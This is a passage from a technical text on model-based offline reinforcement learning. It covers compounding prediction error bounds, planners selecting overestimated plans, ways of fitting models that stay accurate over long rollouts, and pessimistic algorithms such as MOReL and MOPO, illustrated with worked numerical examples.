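As in Ross and Bagnell's theorem, the limit grows as the square of the effective horizon, even if no state drifts gradually. With x = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 99.

This is too generous to error, because tx passes 1 after 100 steps and a probability cannot. The chance that the two runs still agree after t steps is at least (1−x)ᵗ, so a sharper sum is

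Σₜ γᵗ (1 − (1−x)ᵗ) = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−x))

For the same numbers this gives 100 − 50.25 = 49.75, out of a maximum of 100. Lobel and Parr reach the same expression by tracking how much the two distributions over states overlap. Their formula uses the L1 distance, which is 0.02 here, and adds a term for reward error.

No general bound can be smaller. In Lobel and Parr's example, a state gives a reward of 1 per step forever, but the model predicts a probability x at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. With x = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the real return is 100 and the predicted return is 50.25. The model's mistake has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to 0.9801.

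| Total variation error per step | Usual bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The two bounds agree while the error per step is small compared with 1 − γ, and the square law holds only in that range. At an error of 0.001, moving from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the tight bound by about 100, from 0.089 to 9.0. Moving to 0.999 multiplies it by only 55, to 500, where the maximum possible is 1,000. Some guarantees for penalised planning avoid polynomial growth with the horizon.

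The tight bound still guarantees little. It applies to one policy, but a planner compares at least two, so Lobel and Parr double it to bound the loss from planning in the wrong model. In the example, the doubled bound allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100.

It also assumes that x holds at every state and action, which can't be confirmed from logged data. Luo and colleagues give a version that uses the model's error on the data instead, and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. That term is 2√2/(1−γ)² × √ε_π for rewards up to 1, where ε_π is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities at any state. At γ = 0.99 it passes the ceiling of 100 once ε_π exceeds about 0.0000125. So the guarantee covers only policies almost identical to the old one, which are of little use for improving on it.

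### Planning picks out the model's mistakes

Drift and value error arise even when nobody chooses anything. Model exploitation comes from the choosing.

Suppose a planner compares 100 options that are equally good in reality. The model's estimate of each is off by an independent random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it isn't biased about any of them. The planner takes the option with the highest estimate. The chance that a single error stays below 2 is 0.977, and the chance that all 100 do is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Nine times out of ten, then, the winner's value is overestimated by more than two standard deviations. The average overestimate is 2.5, and it rises slowly with the number of options:

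| Options compared | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006). *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, describes it for learned world models.

In this example the curse makes the result worse than predicted, but it doesn't lead to a worse choice, since all the options are equally good. It starts to do harm when the model is less certain about some options than others. Suppose the data cover 95 of the 100 options well, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, and the other five poorly, with errors of standard deviation 1. The planner then picks one of those five about 92% of the time. If they are really worse than the rest by 0.5, it still picks one of them 72% of the time, so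 it does worse on average than picking a well-covered option at random. The planner has no preference for novelty, but it tends to choose poorly covered options because they have the largest errors.

The figure of 2.5 is for independent errors, but real models tend to make similar errors on similar plans. If the errors of any two options have a correlation of 0.75, the average overestimate halves to 1.25. An error that all options share does not affect the choice. The curse also matters little when the real differences between options are large compared with the errors.

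Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, isolated the effect of search by varying the amount of search while holding the plan length fixed. They used a model released by other researchers and planned with the cross-entropy method, which samples candidate action sequences, keeps the best, samples again around those, and repeats. Each round drew 300 sequences of 25 actions and kept 30. The task was to steer through a door in a wall, with 148 combinations of start and goal, and they executed the current plan after every round. The share of problems solved peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

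The failure is common but not universal. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved along the way, and the other six lost at most 8%. Limiting actions to the range in the training data cut the loss on the wall task from 52% to 37%, but the loss stayed at 16% on a cube-moving task, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The model's own score could not separate good plans from bad ones. On the wall task, it ranked a successful plan above a failed one 51% of the time, which is about chance. The wall model also had a specific flaw that the planner could exploit, because some position labels in its training data did not match the images.

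*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested whether search itself was to blame by running the same planner with a reward estimate learned from human preferences and with a perfect one. With the learned estimate, harder search lowered the real return on every task but one. The exception was a window-opening task, where varying the plan did little harm and the estimate was good enough for selection to more than make up for it. With the perfect estimate, harder search preserved or improved the return on every task but one. The experiment concerns a learned reward, but a planner using learned dynamics faces the same problem, since it also maximises a number that is partly wrong.

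*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found much less trouble with longer plans. It compared the predicted return of each executed plan with the return the robot then received. Every planner overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. Most of the overestimate was already present at the shortest horizon, and the paper attributes it to a value estimate that was optimistic by design. It found no evidence that its gradient-based planner exploited the model more than random sampling did. How much a planner exploits a model thus depends on the model's errors and on how hard the planner searches, and plan length alone determines neither.

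### What each remedy can change

A shorter rollout reduces drift because the error has fewer steps in which to grow. It also reduces the value error. Suppose the planner runs the model for only five steps and then adds the exact value of the state it has reached. With an error of 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, the coupling argument bounds the error in return at 4.8, down from 49.75. With a single step, the bound is 0.99. In practice the value at the cut-off is a learned estimate with its own errors, and Ni and colleagues saw severe overestimation when they cut rollouts too early.

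Short rollouts can reduce the errors and the number of plans to choose from, but the planner still favours plans whose value the model overestimates. A planner that chooses among 100 single actions, with independent errors of one unit in their estimated values, overestimates the value of the one it picks by the same 2.5 units. The robot in the safe/jump example jumped even when it looked only two steps ahead.

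| Remedy | Drift in the state | Error in the return | Selection by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter rollouts | reduces it | reduces it, if the value at the cut-off is accurate | may weaken it, does not remove it |
| Better fit to the data | reduces it near the data | reduces it near the data | little effect where data are missing |
| A model that stretches errors less | reduces it | reduces it when rewards are smooth | no direct effect |
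| Replanning from each measured state | resets it at every real step | remains within each plan | repeats the selection at every step |
| Less search | no effect | no effect | weakens it, but also finds fewer good plans |
| Penalties for leaving the data | indirect | indirect | acts on it directly |
| New data from the learned policy | reduces it where the policy goes | reduces it where the policy goes | exposes the overrated options |

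A low rollout error on recorded actions is weak evidence that a model will work well for planning. *FlexiWorld* (2026) makes this point about tests on an expert's actions, because control depends on the actions that the planner generates. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how optimised action sequences lead a model into states that are rare or absent in its training data.

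Zymla and colleagues' ANYmal experiment supports the same conclusion. Their best model had an error of 0.389 over 160 steps, against 0.429 for one trained on a fixed 32-step forecast. They saw no clear difference between walking policies trained inside the two models. Penalising uncertain predictions more strongly did narrow the gap between the return the model predicted and the return the policy earned in the simulator, although the predicted return also fell.

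## Fitting a model that stays accurate when run forward

Accuracy over long rollouts does not guarantee a good policy, but a policy can't learn much in a model whose predictions diverge after ten steps. Before planning, an engineer working from logged data has to choose a training target, a network, a loss and how many models to train, and each choice corrects a different fault.

### The trouble with one-step training

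By default, the model is trained to predict the next state. Each recorded transition supplies one training example, so the input is always a state that the real system visited. After the first step of a rollout, the model instead receives its own prediction as input, and that prediction may be a state that could never occur.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) gives an example from a simple video game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each bullet fired and earns 10 for each hit, or 20 if the bullet lands in the same column as the target's bullseye, a white dot that slides back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the nearby pixels of the previous image. Everything in the game is predictable this way except the bullseye's next position when it is in the centre, because you can't tell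 from one image which way it is moving.

This seemingly minor flaw made planning nearly useless in the model with the lowest possible one-step error, even though an agent can score well without ever aiming at a bullseye. The model soon produced an image with misplaced bullseyes, which the real game never displays. The training data contained nothing like it, so the next prediction was worse, and within a few steps the targets themselves tended to vanish. Another model in the same class makes identical errors on real images, so its one-step error on the data is the same, but it still gives sensible predictions for impossible images and works well for planning.

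### Training on the model's own predictions

Talvitie's remedy, first proposed in 2014 as Hallucinated Replay, runs the game and the model side by side with the same actions. The model learns to predict the game's next real image from its own flawed image, so that its predictions move back towards the real game after a mistake. In Shooter with moving bullseyes, this training led to a good policy, while ordinary one-step training with the same planner did not. When the bullseyes stood still, so that the model class contained a perfect model, ordinary training did better.

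Talvitie collected new play in every round, but the same idea can be applied to logged data. The model starts in a recorded state and runs forward using the recorded actions, and each prediction is scored against the recorded state at that step.

Self-correcting training works poorly when the system is random. Suppose a fair coin lands and then stays as it fell. A perfect model started before the toss will produce tails in half of the cases where the record has heads. Self-correcting training then trains the model to predict heads from tails. The model that best fits this data predicts that a coin that has already landed has a 50% chance of turning over at every step, which is false. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with a robot whose foot sometimes slips at random. Talvitie's guarantee therefore covers only deterministic systems, and only policies whose actions do not depend on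 the current state. For those, the error on the model's own states gives a tighter bound on the value error than the one-step error does.

Using one model for every step of the rollout can also set off a feedback loop. If the model's rollout has already lost a target, and the training data pair that image with a real one that still shows the target, the model learns that targets can appear from nowhere. This error distorts its later rollouts, which become the next training inputs. In the version of Shooter with fixed bullseyes, a single model did worse the longer its training rollouts were, even though a perfect model was available. Talvitie's theory avoids the loop by training a separate model for each step, which is less practical. The practical alternative is to use one model and keep the training rollouts short, but then the theory's guarantee no longer applies.

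### Predicting several steps at once

Another approach is to avoid feeding predicted states back into the model. Asadi, Kim and colleagues trained a separate function for each number of steps h up to a limit H (*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, 2019). Each function takes the starting state and a sequence of h actions and predicts the state after the last action. A policy still needs the intermediate states to choose its actions, but the rollout predicts each of them directly from the same real starting state.

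Their bounds for deterministic systems, which leave out discounting, make the trade visible. Let K be the most that the reward changes per unit of distance between states. With a one-step model, the error in the value of an H-step rollout is at most

K × Σ (H − h) × (one-step error at step h), summed over h = 1 to H − 1

because a mistake at step h carries into all the states after it. With the multi-step model it is at most

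K × Σ (error of the h-step prediction), over the same range.

With H = 8, K = 1 and a one-step error of 0.01, the first limit is 0.28. If the longer predictions are also off by only 0.01, the second limit is 0.07. If their error grows in proportion to the number of steps, reaching 0.07 at seven steps, the second limit is also 0.28 and the multi-step model has no advantage. It helps only when the error of a direct prediction over h steps is less than h times the one-step error.

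On three small simulated tasks, balancing a pole, swinging up a two-jointed arm and landing a spacecraft, the multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model with lookaheads of up to eight steps. Learning H functions takes H times as much computation as learning one, though the total running time was always less than double that of the one-step model. The agents collected their own data as they learned, so the tests did not cover two difficulties of learning from a fixed log.

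A multi-step model needs a log that covers sequences of actions. With two actions there are 256 different eight-action sequences, and a planner evaluating new plans will usually need predictions for sequences that aren't in the log. A one-step model can make these predictions by chaining separate transitions, but a multi-step model has to generalise to the whole sequence.

The other difficulty occurs when the system is random and the recorded controller reacted to what happened. Suppose a stride causes a slip with probability 0.1, and the controller braces after a slip and otherwise strides again. In the log, a second stride follows only when the first did not slip. A two-step model fitted to this log therefore estimates a 10% risk of a slip during the plan "stride, stride", which is the risk on the second stride alone. The true risk of at least one slip is 19%, and more data from the same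 controller will not correct the error. The one-step model gives the correct risk because its data include slips on the first stride.

Multi-step models have nevertheless done well offline. According to Ni and colleagues, ADMPO, a 2025 method, uses a recurrent network that predicts over varying numbers of steps and supports rollouts of up to 50 steps. Its 2026 successor, ADM-v2, runs whole episodes of 1,000 steps. ADM-v2 relies on a penalty for uncertain predictions, and when the penalty is light, very long rollouts can lower its performance. Ni and colleagues' own method keeps the plain one-step target and relies on the network design and a cut-off for uncertain predictions. It averaged 80.1 over the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, against 81.0 for ADMPO. The two methods differ in many other ways, but the scores are little evidence that the training target decides the outcome.

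### Generating a whole trajectory

A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small stages. Fitted to recorded trajectories, it can produce a stretch of future states and rewards together rather than one step at a time. *Diffusion World Model* (2024), by Ding, Zhang and colleagues, used such a model on D4RL. Given the current state, an action and a target return, the model generates the following states and rewards, which the learner uses to estimate the action's value. This method scored 44% higher than one-step models used the same way, and about the same as good methods that use no model. The chapter on this model in Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combines it with three offline learning methods.

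This design stops errors from feeding back into the model, but the generated future does not depend on the evaluated policy's later actions. It continues as recorded trajectories with a similar return did. This makes the value estimate cautious, which can be useful offline. However, the model can't predict what would happen under a different sequence of actions, which is the main thing planning requires.

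### Jumps of varying length

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Step*, fitted a single model that predicts over several distances. An encoder compresses each camera image into 192 numbers, and the model predicts in that compressed space. Their baseline, LeWorldModel, predicts one block of five actions ahead. The new model accepts one to five blocks and predicts the compressed state at the end in a single jump of up to 25 actions. Training starts with one-block jumps and adds longer ones in stages, because training on all lengths from the start was less stable.

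The controller plans by searching over sequences of 25 actions, each cut into jumps. LeWorldModel has to run five times to reach the end of a sequence, taking its own output as input four times, while the new model can reach it in one or two jumps. In each test, the goal was an image from the same held-out recording as the start, taken 25 to 100 steps later. The tasks were to steer a dot through a door between two rooms (TwoRoom), to push a T-shaped block into position (PushT), and to place a cube with a robot arm.

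| Success rate (%) | One-step model | Variable jumps, one schedule for all tasks | Variable jumps, best schedule for each setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goal 25 steps away | 88 | 96 | 96 |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | 36 | 60 | 68 |
| PushT, 25 steps | 90 | 94 | 94 |
| PushT, 100 steps | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Cube, 25 steps | 74 | 68 | 74 |
| Cube, 100 steps | 42 | 44 | 50 |
| Average of all 12 settings | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.0 |

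The rise from 36% to 68% on TwoRoom is the largest at that distance. It comes from the last column, where Du and colleagues picked the best of several schedules for each setting after seeing the results. The middle column uses one schedule everywhere, with long jumps early in the plan and shorter ones near its end. All five schedules they tried beat the one-step model on average, by 6 to 9 points, so the average gain does not depend on which schedule is used, but the gain does vary by task. The schedule that reached 68% on TwoRoom solved only 4% of the PushT problems at the same distance, half as many as the one-step model.

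Reduced drift may not explain the whole gain. The controller had only 50 steps to reach goals up to 100 steps ahead in the recording, so some failures may reflect the time limit. The longer training target also changed the encoder, and a linear readout recovered the block's angle more accurately from the encoder's output. A better encoder would help the planner measure its distance from the goal even if the rollouts were no more accurate. All the success rates are even percentages, which suggests 50 trials per setting. If so, the PushT result at 100 steps is six successes against four.

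### Layer normalisation

The choice of network determines how large a bad prediction can get. A common design predicts the change in state and adds it to the current state. Far from the data, the predicted change can grow with the size of the state. If each step adds 10% to the state, the state grows 190-million-fold in 200 steps.

Layer normalisation prevents this. Suppose the network turns the state and action into m internal features. The normalisation subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, after which the squares of the features always add up to m. The list of features, seen as a vector, then has length √m, however extreme the input. The next operation sets negative features to zero, which can only shorten the vector. Finally the output layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W, which can lengthen a vector by at most a fixed factor ‖W‖. The average predicted change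 per step therefore obeys

‖ŝₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ‖ ≤ ‖W‖ √m

and after H steps the prediction lies at most H ‖W‖ √m from where it started. With 256 features and ‖W‖ = 0.05, one step can cover at most 0.8 and 200 steps at most 160. The derivation is for the plain form of the normalisation. Common versions also learn a scale for each feature, and the scales then enter the limit.

This limits how far the predictions travel but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. The error after H steps is at most the distance the prediction has travelled plus the distance the real system has travelled, so it grows no faster than linearly if the real system stays within a bounded region. A model that is moderately wrong at every step easily satisfies the limit. Model 1 in the safe/jump example also satisfies it, since its only mistake is that it predicts a plausible but wrong landing place.

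Ni and colleagues tested layer normalisation on models fitted to six datasets. They ran each set of models on recorded actions from three kinds of data, which gave 18 setups with 200 rollouts each, and applied no cut-off. Without layer normalisation, the error exploded in 16 of the 18 setups, judging by the worst 5% of rollouts, and in 12 of them it exploded even in the median rollout. With layer normalisation, the error exploded in none of the setups.

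The exceptions occurred where the training data included the kind of actions being tested. Both setups that survived without normalisation used models fitted to medium-replay data, the broadest kind, and tested them on random actions, which those data include. Models fitted to data from a random policy also handled random actions without an explosion in the median rollout, but they exploded on the actions of better policies, which a planner moves towards. All these tests replayed recorded actions. A policy trained inside the model may find weaknesses that recorded actions don't reach.

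### How many models to train

Two networks fitted to the same log from different random starting weights make similar predictions where data are plentiful but often differ elsewhere. Ni and colleagues trained up to 100 such networks. They picked one at random for each rollout and used it throughout, so the policy had to do well on average across all of them.

In the safe/jump example, a robot that plans with a single model will jump if that model wrongly predicts the ledge. If the robot instead maximises its average return across many models, it jumps only if more than 90% of them predict the ledge.

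On the D4RL locomotion datasets, the average score was 80.1 with an ensemble of 100 models, 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5. The effect of ensemble size varied widely between tasks, and more models did not always help. On one walker2d dataset the score fell from 106.4 with 100 models to 55.8 with 5, while on halfcheetah data from a random policy the smaller ensembles did slightly better. On three tasks with a simulated robot hand, the score was 32.6 with 5 models and 30.0 with 20.

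Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for 100 models, which puts the smaller ensembles at a disadvantage. Ensemble size also affects the uncertainty estimate used to decide when to stop a rollout, so the scores do not isolate the benefit of averaging. Training a large ensemble takes a moderate amount of time: on one halfcheetah dataset, training 128 models and keeping the best 100 took 6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.2 hours for 8 models.

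Adding more models can't remove an error that all of them share. If no network of the chosen kind can represent the lag in a valve, 100 of them will make similar mistakes and their predictions will agree. The same can happen in regions with no data, when networks of the same design extrapolate in the same way.

### When no candidate model is right

In the agnostic case, the choice of loss affects which parts of the data the model predicts poorly. Suppose two candidate models predict how far a robot moves in one step, and 1% of the data comes from slippery floor.

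| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on dry floor (99% of the data) | 5 cm | 0 |
| Error on slippery floor (1%) | 5 cm | 49 cm |
| Mean squared error on the data (m²) | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Mean squared error for a policy that walks only on slippery floor (m²) | 0.0025 | 0.24 |

Least squares selects model B because the inputs where it has a large error are rare in the data. On the slippery floor, model B's squared error is 96 times that of model A, and a policy that walks only there has a coverage ratio of 100. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) call this **misspecification amplification** in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that some candidate is within ε of the truth at every input, so its squared error is at most ε². If C is the largest ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in the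 data, least squares can select a model whose squared error in use is almost C × ε², even with infinite data. The coverage ratio appears in Ross and Bagnell's theorem for the same reason.

Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares the candidates in pairs. For each pair, it compares squared errors only on inputs where the two predictions differ by at least a threshold of about 3ε. Each candidate receives the score from its worst comparison, and the method selects the candidate with the lowest score. In the example ε is 5 cm, so the threshold is 15 cm. The two models differ by 5 cm on dry floor, so the method ignores those data, and model B's perfect predictions there don't count in its favor. On slippery floor the models differ by far more than 15 cm, and model A is much closer to the records, so the method selects model A.

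In general, the error that remains with unlimited data is then at most the same constant times ε² for any finite coverage ratio. Coverage still affects how much data is needed, since a ratio of 100 leaves about a hundredth of the sample to learn from.

The guarantee assumes that one candidate is close to the truth everywhere. If model B were the only candidate, any method that must return a candidate would return it, and its average error on the data would still look small. A log cannot be used to check this assumption at states and actions it does not contain. Amortila and colleagues applied the method to learned value estimates. Applying it to dynamics models would require a class containing a model that predicts the next state well at every state and action, and an error of 5 cm per step would still accumulate over a rollout. The method also compares each candidate with every other, which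 is easy for two models but hard for a class of neural networks with millions of weights.

Even a model that is as accurate as possible at every state may not give the best plan. In the ledge example, the most accurate deterministic model predicts a solid ledge, and planning with it gives a return of 50.6. A model that always predicts collapse is wrong 99 times out of 100, but planning with it avoids the ledge and earns 90, the best possible return. Disagreement-based regression would also select the solid-ledge model, since its prediction is closer to the truth.

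A fitting loss measures how often a prediction is wrong, and by how much. How well a plan works also depends on how much reward is at stake and on whether the model overvalues or undervalues the action. Talvitie notes that two groups had made this point by 2013, and that both proposed tuning the model directly for the reward its planner earns. That requires running the planner's policy in the real system, which is not possible offline. Other objectives weight each error by its effect on the predicted value, but they need a good estimate of that value.

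### Large world models and fixed recordings

Large models trained on video raise the question of whether scale can replace new data. In reinforcement learning, "world model" has usually meant a dynamics model and a reward model. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the term has widened to include general simulators trained on large video collections, and still lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges.

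There is good evidence that such models can produce useful behaviour from recordings alone. In 2025, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta presented V-JEPA 2, which first learned from more than a million hours of video without action labels. The team then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to fit a predictor that takes actions as input. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects by replanning with this predictor, although the team had collected no data from those robots.

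Dreamer 4, from Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*), is closer to the Batch procedure because its policy trains inside the model. The data were about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. Finding diamonds in the game takes a long chain of steps, such as gathering wood and making tools. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to do this from recordings alone, and it did better than a policy that only copied the players, but it still found a diamond in fewer than one episode in a hundred.

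The recordings covered a wide range of play, including most of the steps towards a diamond. The policy started as a copy of the recorded players, and training inside the model penalised it for moving far from that copy. Both features keep the coverage ratio low, so Dreamer 4's success does not show that a large model would predict correctly for a policy that moves far from the recorded behaviour.

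## Penalising what the data do not cover

Dreamer 4 stayed near the recorded play because its training penalised the policy for departing from the players' choices. A less restrictive approach lets the policy go anywhere the model predicts well and penalises it for going elsewhere. This approach, called **pessimism** or conservatism, directly addresses the learned policy's own coverage ratio, the term that undermines Ross and Bagnell's guarantee.

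The loss against a rival policy π′ has three parts, and only the amount by which the model overvalues the learned policy π̂ depends on where π̂ goes. If a model never overvalued any policy, that part would be zero or negative for every policy the planner could return, and the data would not have to cover them all. Such a model would undervalue some rivals, but one can choose a rival that the data cover, such as the behaviour policy.

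Two groups built algorithms on this idea in 2020. They differ in how they make the uncovered places look bad.

### MOReL: one bad state for everything unknown

MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, starts as Batch does, by fitting a dynamics model. It then classifies a state-action pair as known if the model's prediction there is guaranteed to lie within a total variation distance α of the truth. All other pairs are unknown, even if the model happens to be right about them.

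Next, MOReL edits the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives the lowest possible reward at every step. The predictions for known pairs stay the same. The planner then looks for the best policy in the edited model.

Suppose the log in the safe/jump example contains no jumps. Then "safe" counts as known and "jump" as unknown, even if the fitted model predicts a landing on the ledge. The lowest reward is 0, so in the edited model a jump earns 0.9 and then nothing. Playing safe is worth 90, so the planner chooses it.

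The guarantee rests on two properties of the edited model. It overvalues no policy by more than its errors on known pairs, because a rollout that leaves the known region gets the worst possible reward from then on. And it undervalues a policy only by those same errors plus whatever the policy loses at HALT. In the notation used for Ross and Bagnell's theorem, and with the starting state known, the result is:

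J(π̂) ≥ J(π′) − ε_plan − 2γR/(1−γ)² × α − R/(1−γ) × E[γ^T]

T is the number of steps before the rival first takes an unknown action in the real system, and it is infinite if the rival never does. The formula no longer depends on the learned policy's coverage.

The α term equals Ross and Bagnell's error term with both coverage ratios at their minimum of 1, so the model must still be very accurate. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the term is already 1.98 when α is 0.0001. The condition is also stricter in one respect, since α must bound the model error at every known pair and not just on average.

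The last term penalises missing data less severely than a coverage ratio does. It is 100, its maximum, for a rival policy that takes an unknown action immediately, 13.4 if the policy first does so at step 200, and 0.66 if it first does so at step 500. The coverage ratio could be infinite in all three cases.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove the guarantee that Batch lacks. With enough data and a good planner, MOReL's policy is, with high probability, about as good as the behaviour policy. For finite problems, the proof needs on the order of 1/d² trajectories, where d is the smallest share of time that the behaviour policy spends on anything it does. If the smallest share is 0.0001, spent on a jump, that is on the order of 100 million trajectories.

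### MOPO: a price on uncertainty

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward instead. Its derivation begins with a telescoping lemma that closely resembles the simulation lemma behind Ross and Bagnell's theorem.

Run a policy π in the model for j steps, then switch to the real system for the rest, and call the expected return W_j. With j = 0 this is the real return J(π). As j grows without limit, it becomes the predicted return Ĵ(π). The runs behind W_j and W_{j+1} match up to step j, where they reach the same states and take the same actions. They differ only in whether the real system or the model produces the next state. Adding up the differences W_{j+1} − W_j makes all the intermediate terms cancel and leaves

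Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ/(1−γ) × average over d̂^π of G

Here d̂^π is the share of time π spends in each state-action pair when it runs in the model. G is the expected real value of the next state when it is drawn from the model, minus the expected real value when it is drawn from the true dynamics. For the jumping policy and the model that predicts the ledge, the jump has a weight of 0.01 and G is 100 − 0, so the formula gives the model's overestimate as 99 × 0.01 × 100 = 99.

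Because of the order of the switch, the average here is over states the policy visits in the model, which a computer can simulate, rather than states it visits in the real system, as in the simulation lemma, which nobody can observe offline. The real values inside G are unknown, but they differ by at most R/(1−γ), so |G| is at most R/(1−γ) times the total variation distance between the two predictions.

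Now suppose that a function u(s, a) is never smaller than that distance. Yu and colleagues call such a function an admissible error estimator. Define a penalised reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a), with λ = γR/(1−γ)

and let J̃(π) be the return in the model under r̃. The penalty is always at least γ|G|, so J̃(π) never exceeds the real return J(π), for any policy. Maximising J̃ therefore raises a floor under the real return.

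A short chain then gives the guarantee. The learned policy's real return is at least its penalised return. That is at least the rival's penalised return, if the planner finds the best policy. The rival's penalised return is its predicted return minus λ times U(π′), the discounted sum of u along the rival's rollouts in the model. And the predicted return can fall short of the rival's real return by at most λU(π′) again. So

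J(π̂) ≥ J(π′) − 2λ U(π′)

Again, only the uncertainty along the rival's path matters. If the rival is the behaviour policy, U should be small, because the model was trained on that policy's data.

Yu and colleagues call their distance total variation, but their definition gives the L1 distance, which is twice the usual total variation distance. If rewards run from −r_max to r_max, an implementation that uses the usual distance in their formula applies only half the penalty that the proof needs.

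In the safe/jump example λ is 99. The model that predicts the ledge has a total variation error of 1 at the jump, so an admissible u is 1 there. The penalised reward for jumping is 0.9 − 99 = −98.1. The imagined ledge then adds 99, which brings the total to 0.9, the real return. The second model is right about the jump but gives "safe" a 0.001 chance of the pit, so the penalty on "safe" is 0.099 per step. This lowers the predicted value of "safe" from 81.9 to 72.9, compared with a real return of 90, and the planner still chooses "safe".

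Yu and colleagues say the likely advantage of a soft penalty is that the policy can take a few risky actions and then return to states the data cover. Suppose a shortcut worth 5 in reward passes through one step where the model's error could be as high as 0.02, and MOReL's threshold α is 0.01. MOReL sends that step to HALT, which removes all later reward. MOPO, which uses a soft penalty, subtracts about 2, so the shortcut is still worth taking.

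### When jumping is the better choice

If the jump instead landed on the ledge and earned 99.9, the log would be the same, because it contains no jumps, and each method would make the same decision as before.

| | Plain planning | MOReL | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's value for "safe" | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Planner's value for "jump" | 99.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Choice | jump | safe | safe |
| Real return if a jump leads to the pit | 0.9 | 90 | 90 |
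| Real return if a jump leads to the ledge | 99.9 | 90 | 90 |

Pessimism gives up 9.9 in the world with the ledge. It maximises the worst-case return, whereas jumping one time in ten minimises the worst-case loss. But in the world with the pit, the robot that jumps one time in ten loses 89.1 on a tenth of its attempts, which few engineers would accept for a real machine.

Some loss is unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues prove their lower bound with a chain of states that gives a reward only at the far end. At γ = 0.99 the chain has 47 states, with three actions in each. The behaviour policy either moves back and forth between the first two states or stays at the end collecting the reward. From the second state on, the log contains no example of the action that leads forward. A policy that always takes the forward action reaches the end in 46 steps. Any policy learned from this log needs about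 10,000 on average, and discounting makes rewards after the first few hundred steps count for little.

If the best policy spends 0.2% of its time on state-action pairs missing from the log, the lower bound on the loss is 1.1, while MOReL's guarantee allows a loss of up to 40, even with unlimited data. Both bounds scale the same way with the missing share and the effective horizon, apart from a logarithmic factor, so no algorithm can improve much on MOReL's worst case. The paper states the lower bound for discount factors of 0.95 and above, but the last step of its proof holds only from about 0.989, a range that includes the usual 0.99.

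Pessimism plans for the worst case, which is not the typical one, and it is most wasteful where mistakes do little harm. Ni and colleagues show this with a two-armed slot machine. The log covers only the first arm, which pays out half the time, and the agent then gets 100 pulls. With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulls the first arm and collects about 50. An agent that tried the second arm ten times and then kept whichever arm looked better would collect about 90 if the second arm pays out 90% of the time, and about 46 if it pays out 10% of the time. The same experiment would be ruinous in the safe/jump example, where an agent that falls into the pit gets no second try.

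### Planning against every model that fits

Both algorithms require a measure of one fitted model's error at each state and action. A more general form of pessimism avoids this requirement by keeping many models. Uehara and Sun (2021) proposed one such method in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*.

1. Keep every candidate model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. In the likelihood version, that means every model whose total log-probability for the recorded transitions is within β of the highest.
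2. Give each policy the lowest return that any of the kept models predicts for it.
3. Choose the policy for which this lowest return is highest.

If the true dynamics are among the candidates and β is large enough, step 1 will almost certainly keep them. For every policy, the lowest predicted return is then at most the real return, so the argument from the start of the section applies. Uehara and Sun's table of assumptions shows that Batch needs a finite coverage ratio for all policies, while their method needs one only for the rival. The rival may even be a history-dependent policy.

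The ratio in their analysis is also smaller when the problem has structure. Suppose the state has ten independent parts, and the rival visits certain values of each part twice as often as they appear in the data. The ratio for the whole state can reach 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If each part evolves on its own, the analysis needs only the largest ratio for any single part, which is 2.

*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sets β to 4 log(N/δ), where N is the number of candidate models and δ is the failure probability. With two candidates and δ = 0.05, β is 14.8. Suppose one candidate is the truth, where a jump always ends in the pit, and the other gives the ledge 99% and the pit 1%. Each recorded jump lowers the wrong model's log-likelihood by log 100 = 4.6 relative to the true model's. The gap is 13.8 after three jumps, so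 both models remain, and 18.4 after four, which excludes the wrong one. While both remain, the robot avoids the jump because one of them predicts the pit.

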